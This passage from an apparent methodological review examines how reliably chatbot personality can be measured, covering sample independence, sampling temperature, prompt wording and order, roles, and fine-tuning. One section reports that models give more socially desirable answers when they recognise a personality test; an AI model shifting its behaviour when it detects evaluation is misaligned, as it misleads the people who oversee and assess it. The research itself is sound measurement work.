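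If the 49 families behaved like 49 independent subjects, the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.14, so a true correlation of 0.10 between a word and a trait would be impossible to tell from zero. Testing each of the 24,530 words and phrases in Park and colleagues' vocabulary at the usual 5% threshold would also produce more than 1,200 significant correlations by chance.

More transcripts from the same model do not add subjects to a study. Contreras collected about 258,000 questionnaire answers by giving 25 models 300 items of his own and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, 30 times each. For this reason, he weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once.

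A researcher could create more subjects by combining a few sets of weights with thousands of system prompts. The cheerful tutor and the curt auditor would then count as two subjects. A program trained on such data would learn to recognise the roles in the prompts, which models can already do fairly well, as the study by Wigler and colleagues showed with life stories. It would not learn how one company's weights differ from another's when neither is given a role.

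The program would also need correct scores to learn from. Questionnaires provided these for Facebook users, but they do not give trustworthy scores for models, and there is no agreed substitute. Human ratings of the transcripts could be used to train a program to predict how agreeable a text sounds, but not whether the model behaves agreeably in general. A better standard would be each model's average behaviour over a large and varied set of situations. Researchers would first have to agree on the situations and on how to rate agreeableness in each.

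### Deriving traits from language itself

Another approach does not assume the Big Five at all. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, looked for traits directly in the words of 49,139 American Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words. They made a table with a row for each user and a column for each word or phrase, leaving out very common words such as "the". They then applied factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements with a few hidden quantities:

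M = FL + E

M is the table, F contains each user's scores on the factors, L links the factors to words, and E is what the factors leave unexplained. This step used no questionnaire scores. A standard test suggested three factors, but Kulkarni and colleagues extracted five to compare them with the Big Five. One factor had many swear words at one end and words about family, work and relaxation at the other.

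They tested the factors by predicting other facts about the users. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual values:

| Outcome | Big Five questionnaire | Five language factors | Age and gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| IQ test score | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Number of friends | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Depression questionnaire | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
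| Life satisfaction questionnaire | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The language factors predicted income and IQ better, while the Big Five better predicted the two questionnaires and the number of friends. Part of the advantage on income comes from age, since one factor captured the language of teenagers. But the language factors still predicted income better when both methods also used age and gender (0.38 compared with 0.28).

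Kulkarni and colleagues also found that four of the five factors were fairly stable across six-month periods. The other factor reflected phrases such as "paste this" and "repost", and they think it captured a temporary phase of being new to Facebook. When they repeatedly removed a random fifth of the users and reran the analysis, matching factors correlated at 0.94 on average.

Applying this method to chatbots would not require a true score at the start, but it would require many separately trained models as subjects, each with thousands of words of output. All the models would have to answer the same prompts under comparable system prompts. Otherwise the factors would separate models that were asked about cooking from models that were asked about law. Researchers would also need outcomes outside the analysed text, such as whether a model corrects a user's mistake or finishes a tedious task.

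A stability check would have to remove whole families of models, because removing models at random leaves close relatives in the sample. Contreras did this with five factors he derived from models' answers to statements about their own behaviour, such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. Most factors barely changed when he left out a developer. But when he left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to its original version fell to 0.61, on a measure where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

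Factors found this way need not match the Big Five. None of Contreras's factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after he corrected for the number of tests. An analysis of chatbots' language could therefore measure caution or long-windedness well without producing a score for agreeableness.

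## Repeated samples and sampling temperature

The fifth premise is that a score stays about the same when someone asks the same question again under the same settings. One of those settings, temperature, can change the average score as well as how much the answers vary.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

Before each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. The software divides each logit by the temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula:

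p(token i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σ exp(yⱼ / T)

Here yᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a model answers a questionnaire item with 3, 4 or 5, and the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Over many runs its answers average 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Changing the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For T = 2 this means taking square roots, which gives 0.32, 0.77 and 0.55. Dividing each by their sum, 1.64, gives the last row of the table:

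| Temperature | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 4.17 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 4.14 | 0.71 |

The average rises and then falls, so "the model's score" means little without a stated temperature. The shift can be much larger than in this example. A model that chose 2 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45 would average 3.35 at T = 1 but 2 at T = 0.

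Written answers can change in the same way. If an answer begins with "Thanks" 55% of the time and "Sorry" 45% of the time at T = 1, it never begins with "Sorry" at T = 0. The same applies when a language model scores someone else's text. For example, a scorer whose ratings average 4.2 at T = 1 might answer 4 every time at T = 0, which hides that it was three times as likely to answer 5 as 3.

### Big Five questionnaires at different temperatures

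Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They told each model to respond as if it were a human taking a personality test, and to reply with a single number. They asked each of the 60 items once at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Neuroticism fell as the temperature rose (*r* = −0.59), while extraversion rose (*r* = 0.50). The other three traits had correlations with temperature between −0.19 and 0.16, none statistically significant.

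Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou do not state how many data points these correlations rest on. Six models at 21 temperatures would give 126, but with that many points the correlation of −0.19 for agreeableness would have been significant. The results are much more consistent with 21 points, one per temperature, each averaged over the six models. In that case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.21 for neuroticism and from 0.09 to 0.77 for extraversion. The extraversion result would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing five traits.

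Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty for language models in general, because every point comes from the same six models. An average can also hide opposite trends in individual models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suspect that the models differ in their sensitivity to temperature. They found that answers were fairly steady at temperatures between 0 and 0.5 but unstable above that, so the trends may not hold at low temperatures.

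They draw a parallel with research that links neuroticism to lower creativity in people, though they do not treat temperature as a psychological quantity. A simpler possible explanation is that very high temperatures make the answers 1 to 5 about equally likely, which pulls every trait score towards 3. This would lower neuroticism in models that start above 3 and raise extraversion in models that start below it.

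One run per setting is also a weak basis for comparing settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared independent sessions that used the same temperature, system prompt and random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws). A model's openness scores varied across settings, but repeating a setting did not reproduce its score, and the correlation between matching sessions was about zero. When researchers assigned the model a persona instead, matching sessions correlated at 0.61.

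Some Big Five scores barely change over a narrower range of temperatures. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 1 and the default, with three runs at each setting. BFI-2 scores were very stable across runs and temperatures. Depression and anxiety scores varied much more, as did extraversion and neuroticism scores on an older test, the Eysenck Personality Inventory.

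Part of this contrast may come from the measure of stability, which divides the standard deviation by the average score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 3 is 5% of an average of 60, but 60% of an average of 5. Low scores for depression can therefore look unstable even when they vary by only a few points.

Averages over many items are also steadier than single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Thirty-five items also appeared in two different questionnaires. Each model's average over these items in one questionnaire correlated at 0.915 with its average in the other.

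A higher temperature does not always add noise. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) sent the same message 20 times to each of three simulated people, all played by a DeepSeek model. The standard deviation of their responses stayed between 0.74 and 0.81 at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with no consistent trend. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play a varied group of people at temperatures from 0 to 1. The variance of their scores on one trait was 103% to 107% of the human variance at every temperature. Most of that variation presumably came from the descriptions of the people, which did not change with the temperature.

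### Temperature and ordinary text

Scores based on written answers depend on far more tokens than scores based on single-digit questionnaire answers, and there is less evidence about how temperature affects them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared texts that models wrote in two languages at temperatures of 0 and 1. It found no systematic effect on style, and texts from the same model were similar in style at both temperatures. According to the study, temperature can still noticeably affect meaning.

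Temperature does change what a model writes about. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations at temperatures from 0.1 to 1, for two personas and three airports. In all six combinations, higher temperatures spread the choices more evenly and reduced the share that went to the five most popular destinations.

A trait score that depends on habits of style, such as hedging or using long words, may therefore change less with temperature than one that depends on whether the chatbot happens to offer sympathy. None of these studies tested this with Big Five scores. Researchers could easily do so by asking for help with the same landlord complaint 50 times at each temperature and having raters score the answers without knowing which temperature produced them.

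### What repeating a prompt can measure

If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of σ, the average of K independent answers has a standard error of σ/√K. In the worked example, σ is 0.6, so the standard error is 0.6 for a single answer, 0.3 for the average of four, and 0.06 for the average of 100.

Variation between runs could produce the 0.3-point gap in the five-answer comparison, where model A averaged 4.6 and model B 4.3. If A's score on each question has a standard deviation of 0.6 across runs, its five-question average has a standard error of 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. The difference between two runs of A on the same questions would then have a standard deviation of about 0.38, which is larger than the gap between the models.

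More repeats reduce this error but cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. A hundred answers about the landlord measure very precisely how warm the model is when someone asks about the landlord. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error for an average over n randomly chosen questions with K answers each:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n

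Increasing K shrinks only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, each answer scores 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within questions is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but more samples can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

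Miller also warns against calculating a standard error as if all K × n answers were independent. With five questions and 20 answers to each, that calculation treats 100 related answers as answers to 100 different questions, which usually makes the estimate look far too precise.

Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling error on questionnaire items with one-token answers. If the software reports the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5, they can calculate the average of 4.2 directly. Miller recommends this where possible, but it does not work for written answers or for models that reason before responding.

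### Identical answers at temperature zero

If a researcher asks the same question 100 times at T = 0 and gets the answer 4 every time, the repeats count as only one observation, because the software picks the most likely token each time. They don't show that the score is stable. In the worked example, the same model answers 3 or 5 in 40% of runs at T = 1, and even at T = 0 the answer may change if the items come in a different order.

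Repeated samples can be copies of one another at higher temperatures too. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) gave Llama 2 the same questionnaire five times at each of three temperatures and reported a spread of 0.00 across repeats for every trait. But the openness score under one set of instructions was 3.04 at T = 0.3 and 2.92 at T = 1. Temperature does not change which token is most likely, so a model certain enough to give the same answers in every independent run should have given those answers at both temperatures. The software may have reused the same random numbers for each repeat, in which case the five repeats at each temperature were one observation.

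Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and his example also applies to warmth. Suppose raters mark each answer as warm or not, and the probability of a warm answer at T = 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At T = 0, questions whose probability was above 0.5 always get a warm answer and those below 0.5 never do, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. An average over one answer per question is then no more precise than it was at T = 1, and repeating the questions no longer helps because the answers don't change.

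Temperature can also change the average. If the probabilities of a warm answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, the share of warm answers rises from 67% at T = 1 to 75% at T = 0. T = 0 is the right setting for studying a product that runs at T = 0, but we can't use it to learn how the model behaves at another temperature.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at T = 0. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the service, can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one the model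 picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

According to msuiche in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. Such differences have more time to grow in long conversations, where *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained highly unreliable at T = 0. This variation can't replace sampling at a normal temperature, because it reflects rounding and server traffic instead of the model's probabilities.

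Models also differ greatly in how repeatable their results are at the same temperature. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort statements about values ten times at each temperature. Two Qwen3 models gave the same results every time at both T = 0 and T = 0.7, while GPT-5.1's repeats correlated at only 0.47 at T = 0.

### Models without a temperature setting

Many current models do not let users choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". The same rule applies to requests for token probabilities, so researchers cannot calculate an exact average for these models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values return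 an error.

Google has ignored the temperature setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error when users set it in future generations. Ignoring the setting is worse for research than returning an error, because someone who compared Gemini 3.6 Flash at "T = 0" and "T = 1" would be comparing two runs under the same conditions, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's profile.

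Researchers can still ask such models each question several times and measure how much the scores vary. The result applies to the developer's settings at the time, so a useful report gives the exact model version, the date and the reasoning effort instead of a temperature.

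## Changes in prompt wording, order and role

The sixth premise is that a chatbot's score stays stable when the wording or context of a request changes. For example, a user can ask how to word a complaint to a landlord, or tell the chatbot to write it. The request can open a conversation or follow four others, and the user can be calm or furious. Repeating a single prompt cannot test this premise at any sampling temperature.

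### Which changes should matter

Some prompt changes don't change the meaning of the request, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the questionnaire items, or labelling the answer options A to E instead of 1 to 5. If shuffling the items lowers a model's agreeableness score from 4.6 to 4.0, the difference is measurement error.

Other changes give the model a good reason to behave differently. An instruction to play a curt auditor should lower its agreeableness, and an upset user should get more sympathy than one who asks about a sauce. Someone who spoke to both users in the same way would seem insensitive rather than stable. A description of the model should include these differences, which resemble the "if... then..." patterns that Mischel and Shoda found in children.

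A prompt can also reveal that a test is under way. A model that recognises a personality test may describe itself more favourably. Its scores could then be the same in every test and still be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

A single edit to a prompt can change several things at once. A user who writes "My landlord is ignoring me and I'm at my wits' end" is asking for the same help as one who writes "How do I complain to my landlord?", but is also telling the model about their mood. Even a yes-or-no question mixes several factors. Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" is a verdict, a particular word and the last option printed, so a single framing can't show which of the three the model is responding to.

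### 250 orders and 100 paraphrases

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless prompt changes with a framework named PERSIST and collected more than two million answers. It used the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), the forerunner of the BFI-2, and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models answered one statement at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. Each model went through the statements in 250 random orders at temperature 0, so nearly all the variation in its answers came from the order.

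The standard deviation of a model's answers to the same statement fell as models grew, but it stayed above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The temperature-0 tests included only one model with more than 400 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B, so they provide little evidence about very large models in general.

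Larger models also described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic. Their scores were often more extreme than typical human scores. Tosato and colleagues note that these extreme scores could explain some of the apparent stability, because an answer already close to 5 has little room to rise.

For the paraphrasing test, another model wrote 100 versions of each statement, and two of the researchers checked them. Paraphrasing made answers more variable than reordering alone did in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but there was no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones. The p-value for the four large models is below 0.01, but a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the test used here, cannot produce a value that low from four pairs of numbers. The calculation must have counted individual questions, so it supports a claim about these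 four models but not about large models in general.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote questionnaire statements that make no sense for a chatbot, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so those statements do not explain the instability.

Reasoning before answering usually increased the variation. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more at higher reasoning effort, and those from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. These tests ran at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at 0, so random sampling contributed to the variation. A model that reasons can produce a different argument in each run and reach a different answer. The GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models generally gave their chosen answers higher probabilities when they reasoned more, so a high probability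 for an answer in one run does not mean that the model will give the same answer in the next. This matters for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which do not let users turn reasoning off.

Recent models are still sensitive to question order. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had a Gemini model answer a media survey as 1,144 simulated Koreans in September 2026. Up to 14% of them changed an answer when the survey was repeated in the same order, compared with up to 32% when the order was random. The effect can be much larger for a particular question. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), the answers to one pair of questions were always both "no" in one order, but both "yes" 39% of the time in the other.

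### Why another study judged the scores reliable

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, came to a much more favourable conclusion with the same 44-item BFI. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, which makes 5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500 settings. They ran four models at temperature 0 in every setting and calculated how much each trait score varied. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation among people for comparison:

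| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues judged GPT-3.5-Turbo reliable because its scores varied less across settings than scores vary among people. Its scores also barely changed over four months of repeated testing. But GPT-4-Turbo's openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness scores varied more with the prompt than they vary among people. Huang and colleagues still describe GPT-4-Turbo's responses as consistent, because most of its results fell in one region of the possible scores.

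The comparison with people is also too lenient, because the relevant comparison is with how much the models differ from one another. The four models' average agreeableness scores ranged only from 4.07 to 4.30, and changing the prompt moved each model's score by much more than that. If the four models are treated as a sample, differences between models account for about 3% of the variation in agreeableness scores. For neuroticism, the share is about 30%, mainly because GPT-4-Turbo averaged 1.48 and the others averaged more than 2. A ranking of the models could be more reliable than these figures suggest if every model gets the same prompt, because any errors the models share would then cancel out.

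Paraphrasing the items also changed scores. Most of the changes Huang and colleagues tested moved GPT-3.5-Turbo's average scores by less than 0.15 points. But two of the five wordings of the items produced average extraversion scores about 0.44 points apart, which is half a standard deviation among people. Both wordings had passed a manual check that they kept the original meaning.

### Whether errors in separate answers cancel

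Tosato and colleagues measured variation in single answers, while Huang and colleagues measured it in trait scores, which average eight to ten answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of different answers have an average correlation of ρ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

For nine answers with a standard deviation of 0.3 each, this gives:

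| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the trait score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The correlation in this formula applies after the scorer has reversed the items that describe the opposite of the trait. Five of the BFI's nine agreeableness statements describe an agreeable person and four describe the opposite. If a prompt makes a model choose numbers 0.3 higher for every statement, most of the error cancels and the agreeableness score rises by only 0.03. If the prompt instead makes the model describe itself more favourably, so that its answers rise by 0.3 on the five statements and fall by 0.3 on the four, the score rises by the full 0.3.

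The 2,500 settings show that errors in different answers can be strongly correlated. GPT-4-Turbo's agreeableness score had a standard deviation of 0.81 across these settings. If the errors in the nine answers behind that score were independent, each answer would need a standard deviation of about 2.4, but the maximum on a 1-to-5 scale is 2.

Some of this variation may come from models misreading the scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo's few outlying results came almost entirely from Arabic and Chinese prompts with numbered options in which 1 meant "strongly agree". Reading such a scale backwards turns a conscientiousness score of 4.7 into 1.3. About 5.6% of GPT-4-Turbo's results were outliers. If all of these came from reading the scale backwards, that alone would produce a standard deviation of almost 0.8 for conscientiousness, and the observed value was 0.80. It would explain much less of the variation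 in extraversion, because the model's usual extraversion score is closer to the midpoint.

Changing only the order of the items seems to affect scores less, at least for some models. In a separate test of 100 settings, Huang and colleagues compared the original item order with random orders. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreeableness scores was 0.40 in both cases, so shuffling added no visible variation.

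When items are shuffled for a model like GPT-3.5-Turbo, it is therefore reasonable to treat the errors in its answers as approximately independent, so averaging nine answers removes much of the noise. This approximation is poor when the instructions, language or answer format changes, and an error of 0.3 points per answer may then stay close to 0.3 in the trait score even after averaging.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

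If a model answers each item in a separate conversation, the order of the items cannot affect its answers. Order matters only when earlier questions and answers remain in the context, where they can push a whole series of later answers in the same direction.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared the two ways of giving a test. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either with each item in a separate conversation or with all of them in one. They ran the questionnaire with three wordings of the items, and also with three wordings of the instructions. The table shows the percentage of items that got the same answer under all three wordings, for four of the models:

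| Model | Reworded items, separate conversations | Reworded items, one conversation | Reworded instructions, separate conversations | Reworded instructions, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54 | 85 | 53 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 65 | 26 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 73 | 13 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 51 | 39 | 17 |

Keeping the conversation history usually made answers more consistent, but not for the small Llama model. When Tosato and colleagues paraphrased the items, they similarly found that conversation history made answers more consistent in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters but much more variable in the smaller ones.

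A model can become more consistent by copying its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues tested this by changing all earlier answers in the conversation to C, the neutral option. The models normally chose C for only two or three of the 120 items. After the change, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

Individual answers can also become more consistent while the overall profile becomes less so. When items were reworded, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer to 28% of them in separate conversations and to 65% in one conversation, but the agreement between its five-trait profiles fell from 83 to 66, where 100 is perfect. If the errors were independent, fewer changed answers should have made the profiles more similar, so the remaining changes in one conversation may have pushed several answers about the same trait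 in the same direction. The evidence is not conclusive, because the measure rescales each profile before comparing it, and three of the seven models had more similar profiles in one conversation than in separate ones.

The two ways of testing also gave different average profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. To see which was more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues had these two models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. Keeping the conversation history reduced the average error by only 4% to 7%, so neither way is clearly more accurate.

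The order of the questions mattered little for the two GPT models in this study. It mattered much more for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when all the items for one trait were grouped together. Grouping them lets an unusual first answer immediately influence the answers to that trait's other items.

Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, found that question order affected the correlations among answers within a questionnaire more than it affected the Big Five trait scores. GPT-4o answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire while simulating American and Chinese-American people. Random ordering reduced the trait scores' performance, apparently at telling the two groups of personas apart, by 21%. The correlation patterns lost 42% when the question orders did not match, but recovered to 84% with a shared order, compared with 76% for the trait scores.

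Yuan concludes that the correlation pattern depends on the order of the questions and is not a property of the persona. We would expect this if each answer is influenced by the ones before it. Changing the order affected the trait scores less, but still made them less accurate, so comparisons between models should keep the order the same. The study covers only one model and two groups of personas.

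### Roles and moods

A role instruction should change a model's scores, and the change can be large. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 3.89 for extraversion by default, but 2.19 when Huang and colleagues assigned it the personality of a reserved person with little energy. Telling the model to answer as such a person worked, but having it pick the personality from a list or putting the personality into a short biography had little effect.

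Roles also affect how much the answers vary. Tosato and colleagues compared a plain assistant with a Buddhist monk, a teacher, a character with antisocial personality disorder, and a character with schizophrenia. Answers varied less for the monk and the teacher than for the assistant, and more for the character with schizophrenia. The antisocial character's answers did not vary significantly more than the assistant's, so the conclusion that misaligned personas are less stable is supported by only one of the two characters.

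A role may matter less when a model judges someone else's text. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers about themselves but had a limited effect on how models labelled texts. If personality ratings follow the same pattern, a role in the chatbot's prompt will affect its profile much more than a role in the scorer's prompt.

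The mood of a conversation has smaller effects than an assigned personality. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a story of about 100 words that evoked a particular emotion, then gave it the BFI. Its neuroticism score averaged 2.45 after an anxious story and 2.00 after a calm one. Its agreeableness score stayed between 4.30 and 4.39 across all 16 emotions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that such changes in atmosphere do not alter the model's traits. That is fair for agreeableness, but the difference in neuroticism is about twice the standard deviation within each condition. In people, we would call this a passing state. The experiment also did not include an upset user. A model comforting an upset user is responding to the user's feelings, and could sound more agreeable without sounding more anxious itself.

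### Signs that a test is under way

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models give more flattering answers when they can infer they are taking a personality test. The researchers used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. When GPT-4 got 20 items at a time instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, scores shifted towards the socially desirable end by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

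When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Longer batches probably affect answers because the model recognizes the test, rather than for other reasons such as keeping its answers consistent. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey had about the same effect as giving it five items at once, even when it saw only one item.

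Paraphrasing the items, changing their order or changing the temperature made little difference to the shift. Using only reversed items reduced it to 0.38 points, so a tendency to agree with statements can't explain all of it. A score that stays stable when items are reworded or shuffled may still be misleading, because the test is still recognisable as a personality test.

Tosato and colleagues told every model that it was being tested, in instructions that began "You are participating in a psychological evaluation." The larger models' extreme scores may partly reflect how they answer such tests, and their profiles in ordinary conversation could be less flattering.

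Salecha and colleagues tested models that are now old, but Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered a questionnaire as 50 simulated people, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits.

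Okada and colleagues also put the statements into pairs. The two statements in a pair concerned different traits but were about equally flattering, and the model had to say which one described it better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait still had a significant shift. The scores matched the simulated people's assigned personalities slightly less well, though most of the correlations remained at 0.50 or above. (The paired version also collected half as many answers, which may explain part of the loss.)

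The models in this experiment were instructed to look good, so the result shows that newer models can easily inflate their scores on a rating scale, but not that they do so whenever they recognise a test. Repeating the experiment by Salecha and colleagues with current models would test this directly.

### Whether fine-tuning steadies the scores

Models might give steadier answers if developers trained them to have a particular personality. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and smaller open models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They then instructed the models to answer a questionnaire as if they had a given profile, in three formats that used numbers, phrases or letters as answers. Fine-tuning made the answers about 15% to 33% less variable.

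The steadier answers were not more accurate. Each profile was high or low on each of five traits, which makes 32 possible profiles, and a model succeeded if its answers matched all five. The best fine-tuned models matched 3 of the 32 profiles, as did a Gemma model with no fine-tuning. Guessing would match one on average. Rajput and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of models and training methods, so chance could easily produce a few results this good.

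The reduced variability may not be an improvement. Rajput and colleagues calculated it over answers for all 32 profiles, and answers should differ between profiles. A fine-tuned model that is less affected by the assigned profile would also give less variable answers. Comparing the variation between prompt formats for the same profile with the variation between profiles would show which explanation is right.

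### From questionnaires to written answers

Some of these problems disappear when a chatbot writes ordinary answers. It has no numbered scale to read backwards, although a language model that scores the answers may still have one. Order cannot matter if every question starts a new conversation. But if all five questions are in one conversation, a chatbot that has already apologised twice may keep the same tone, so the five answers provide less independent evidence than answers from separate conversations.

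Wording can matter more in free text than in a questionnaire, because the answer can repeat words from the prompt. Suppose one user writes "my landlord won't fix a leak" and another writes "my horrible landlord won't fix a disgusting leak". If the answer to the second user repeats "horrible" and "disgusting", a program that counts negative words will count both, and its score will partly reflect the user's vocabulary. In the Facebook data of Eichstaedt and colleagues, 200 words contained about four words for negative emotions, so two repeated words would raise a typical count by half.

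The prompt also sets the topic, and the question affects the scores even when people answer. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) measured signs of psychological symptoms in the language of scripted interviews. For the typical symptom item, the question explained 11% of the variation between answers, with a range from 6% to 15%. Those interviews had a single clinical purpose, while questions about landlords, sauces and the First World War have much less in common. The topic could therefore explain a much larger share of the variation in a chatbot's scores.

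Whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence over the profile. Meyer and colleagues showed that researchers can create an apparent profile for a model by selecting questionnaire items. Someone could do the same with transcripts by asking the model only for comfort or only for criticism.

A fair test of paraphrasing has to keep the topic and the facts the same. A tester could ask for help with the landlord in five different wordings, each in a new conversation, and treat the differences between the scores as error. The difference between the landlord question and the one about a nervous friend partly reflects the friend's need for more warmth. Combining both kinds of difference in one standard deviation would make a chatbot that adapts well to its users look unreliable.

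Prompts that ask for free text can also resemble a test. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) raises this possibility for models that tell stories about pictures, a method psychologists use to assess personality. This possibility also complicates the advice from Chawota and colleagues to use prompts that bring out a particular trait, because "How would you react if a colleague took credit for your work?" sounds much more like a personality test than a question about a sauce does. Researchers could check whether this resemblance affects the answers by asking the same questions with and without a sentence saying that the answers are part of a personality assessment.

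## How many transcripts and how many prompts are needed

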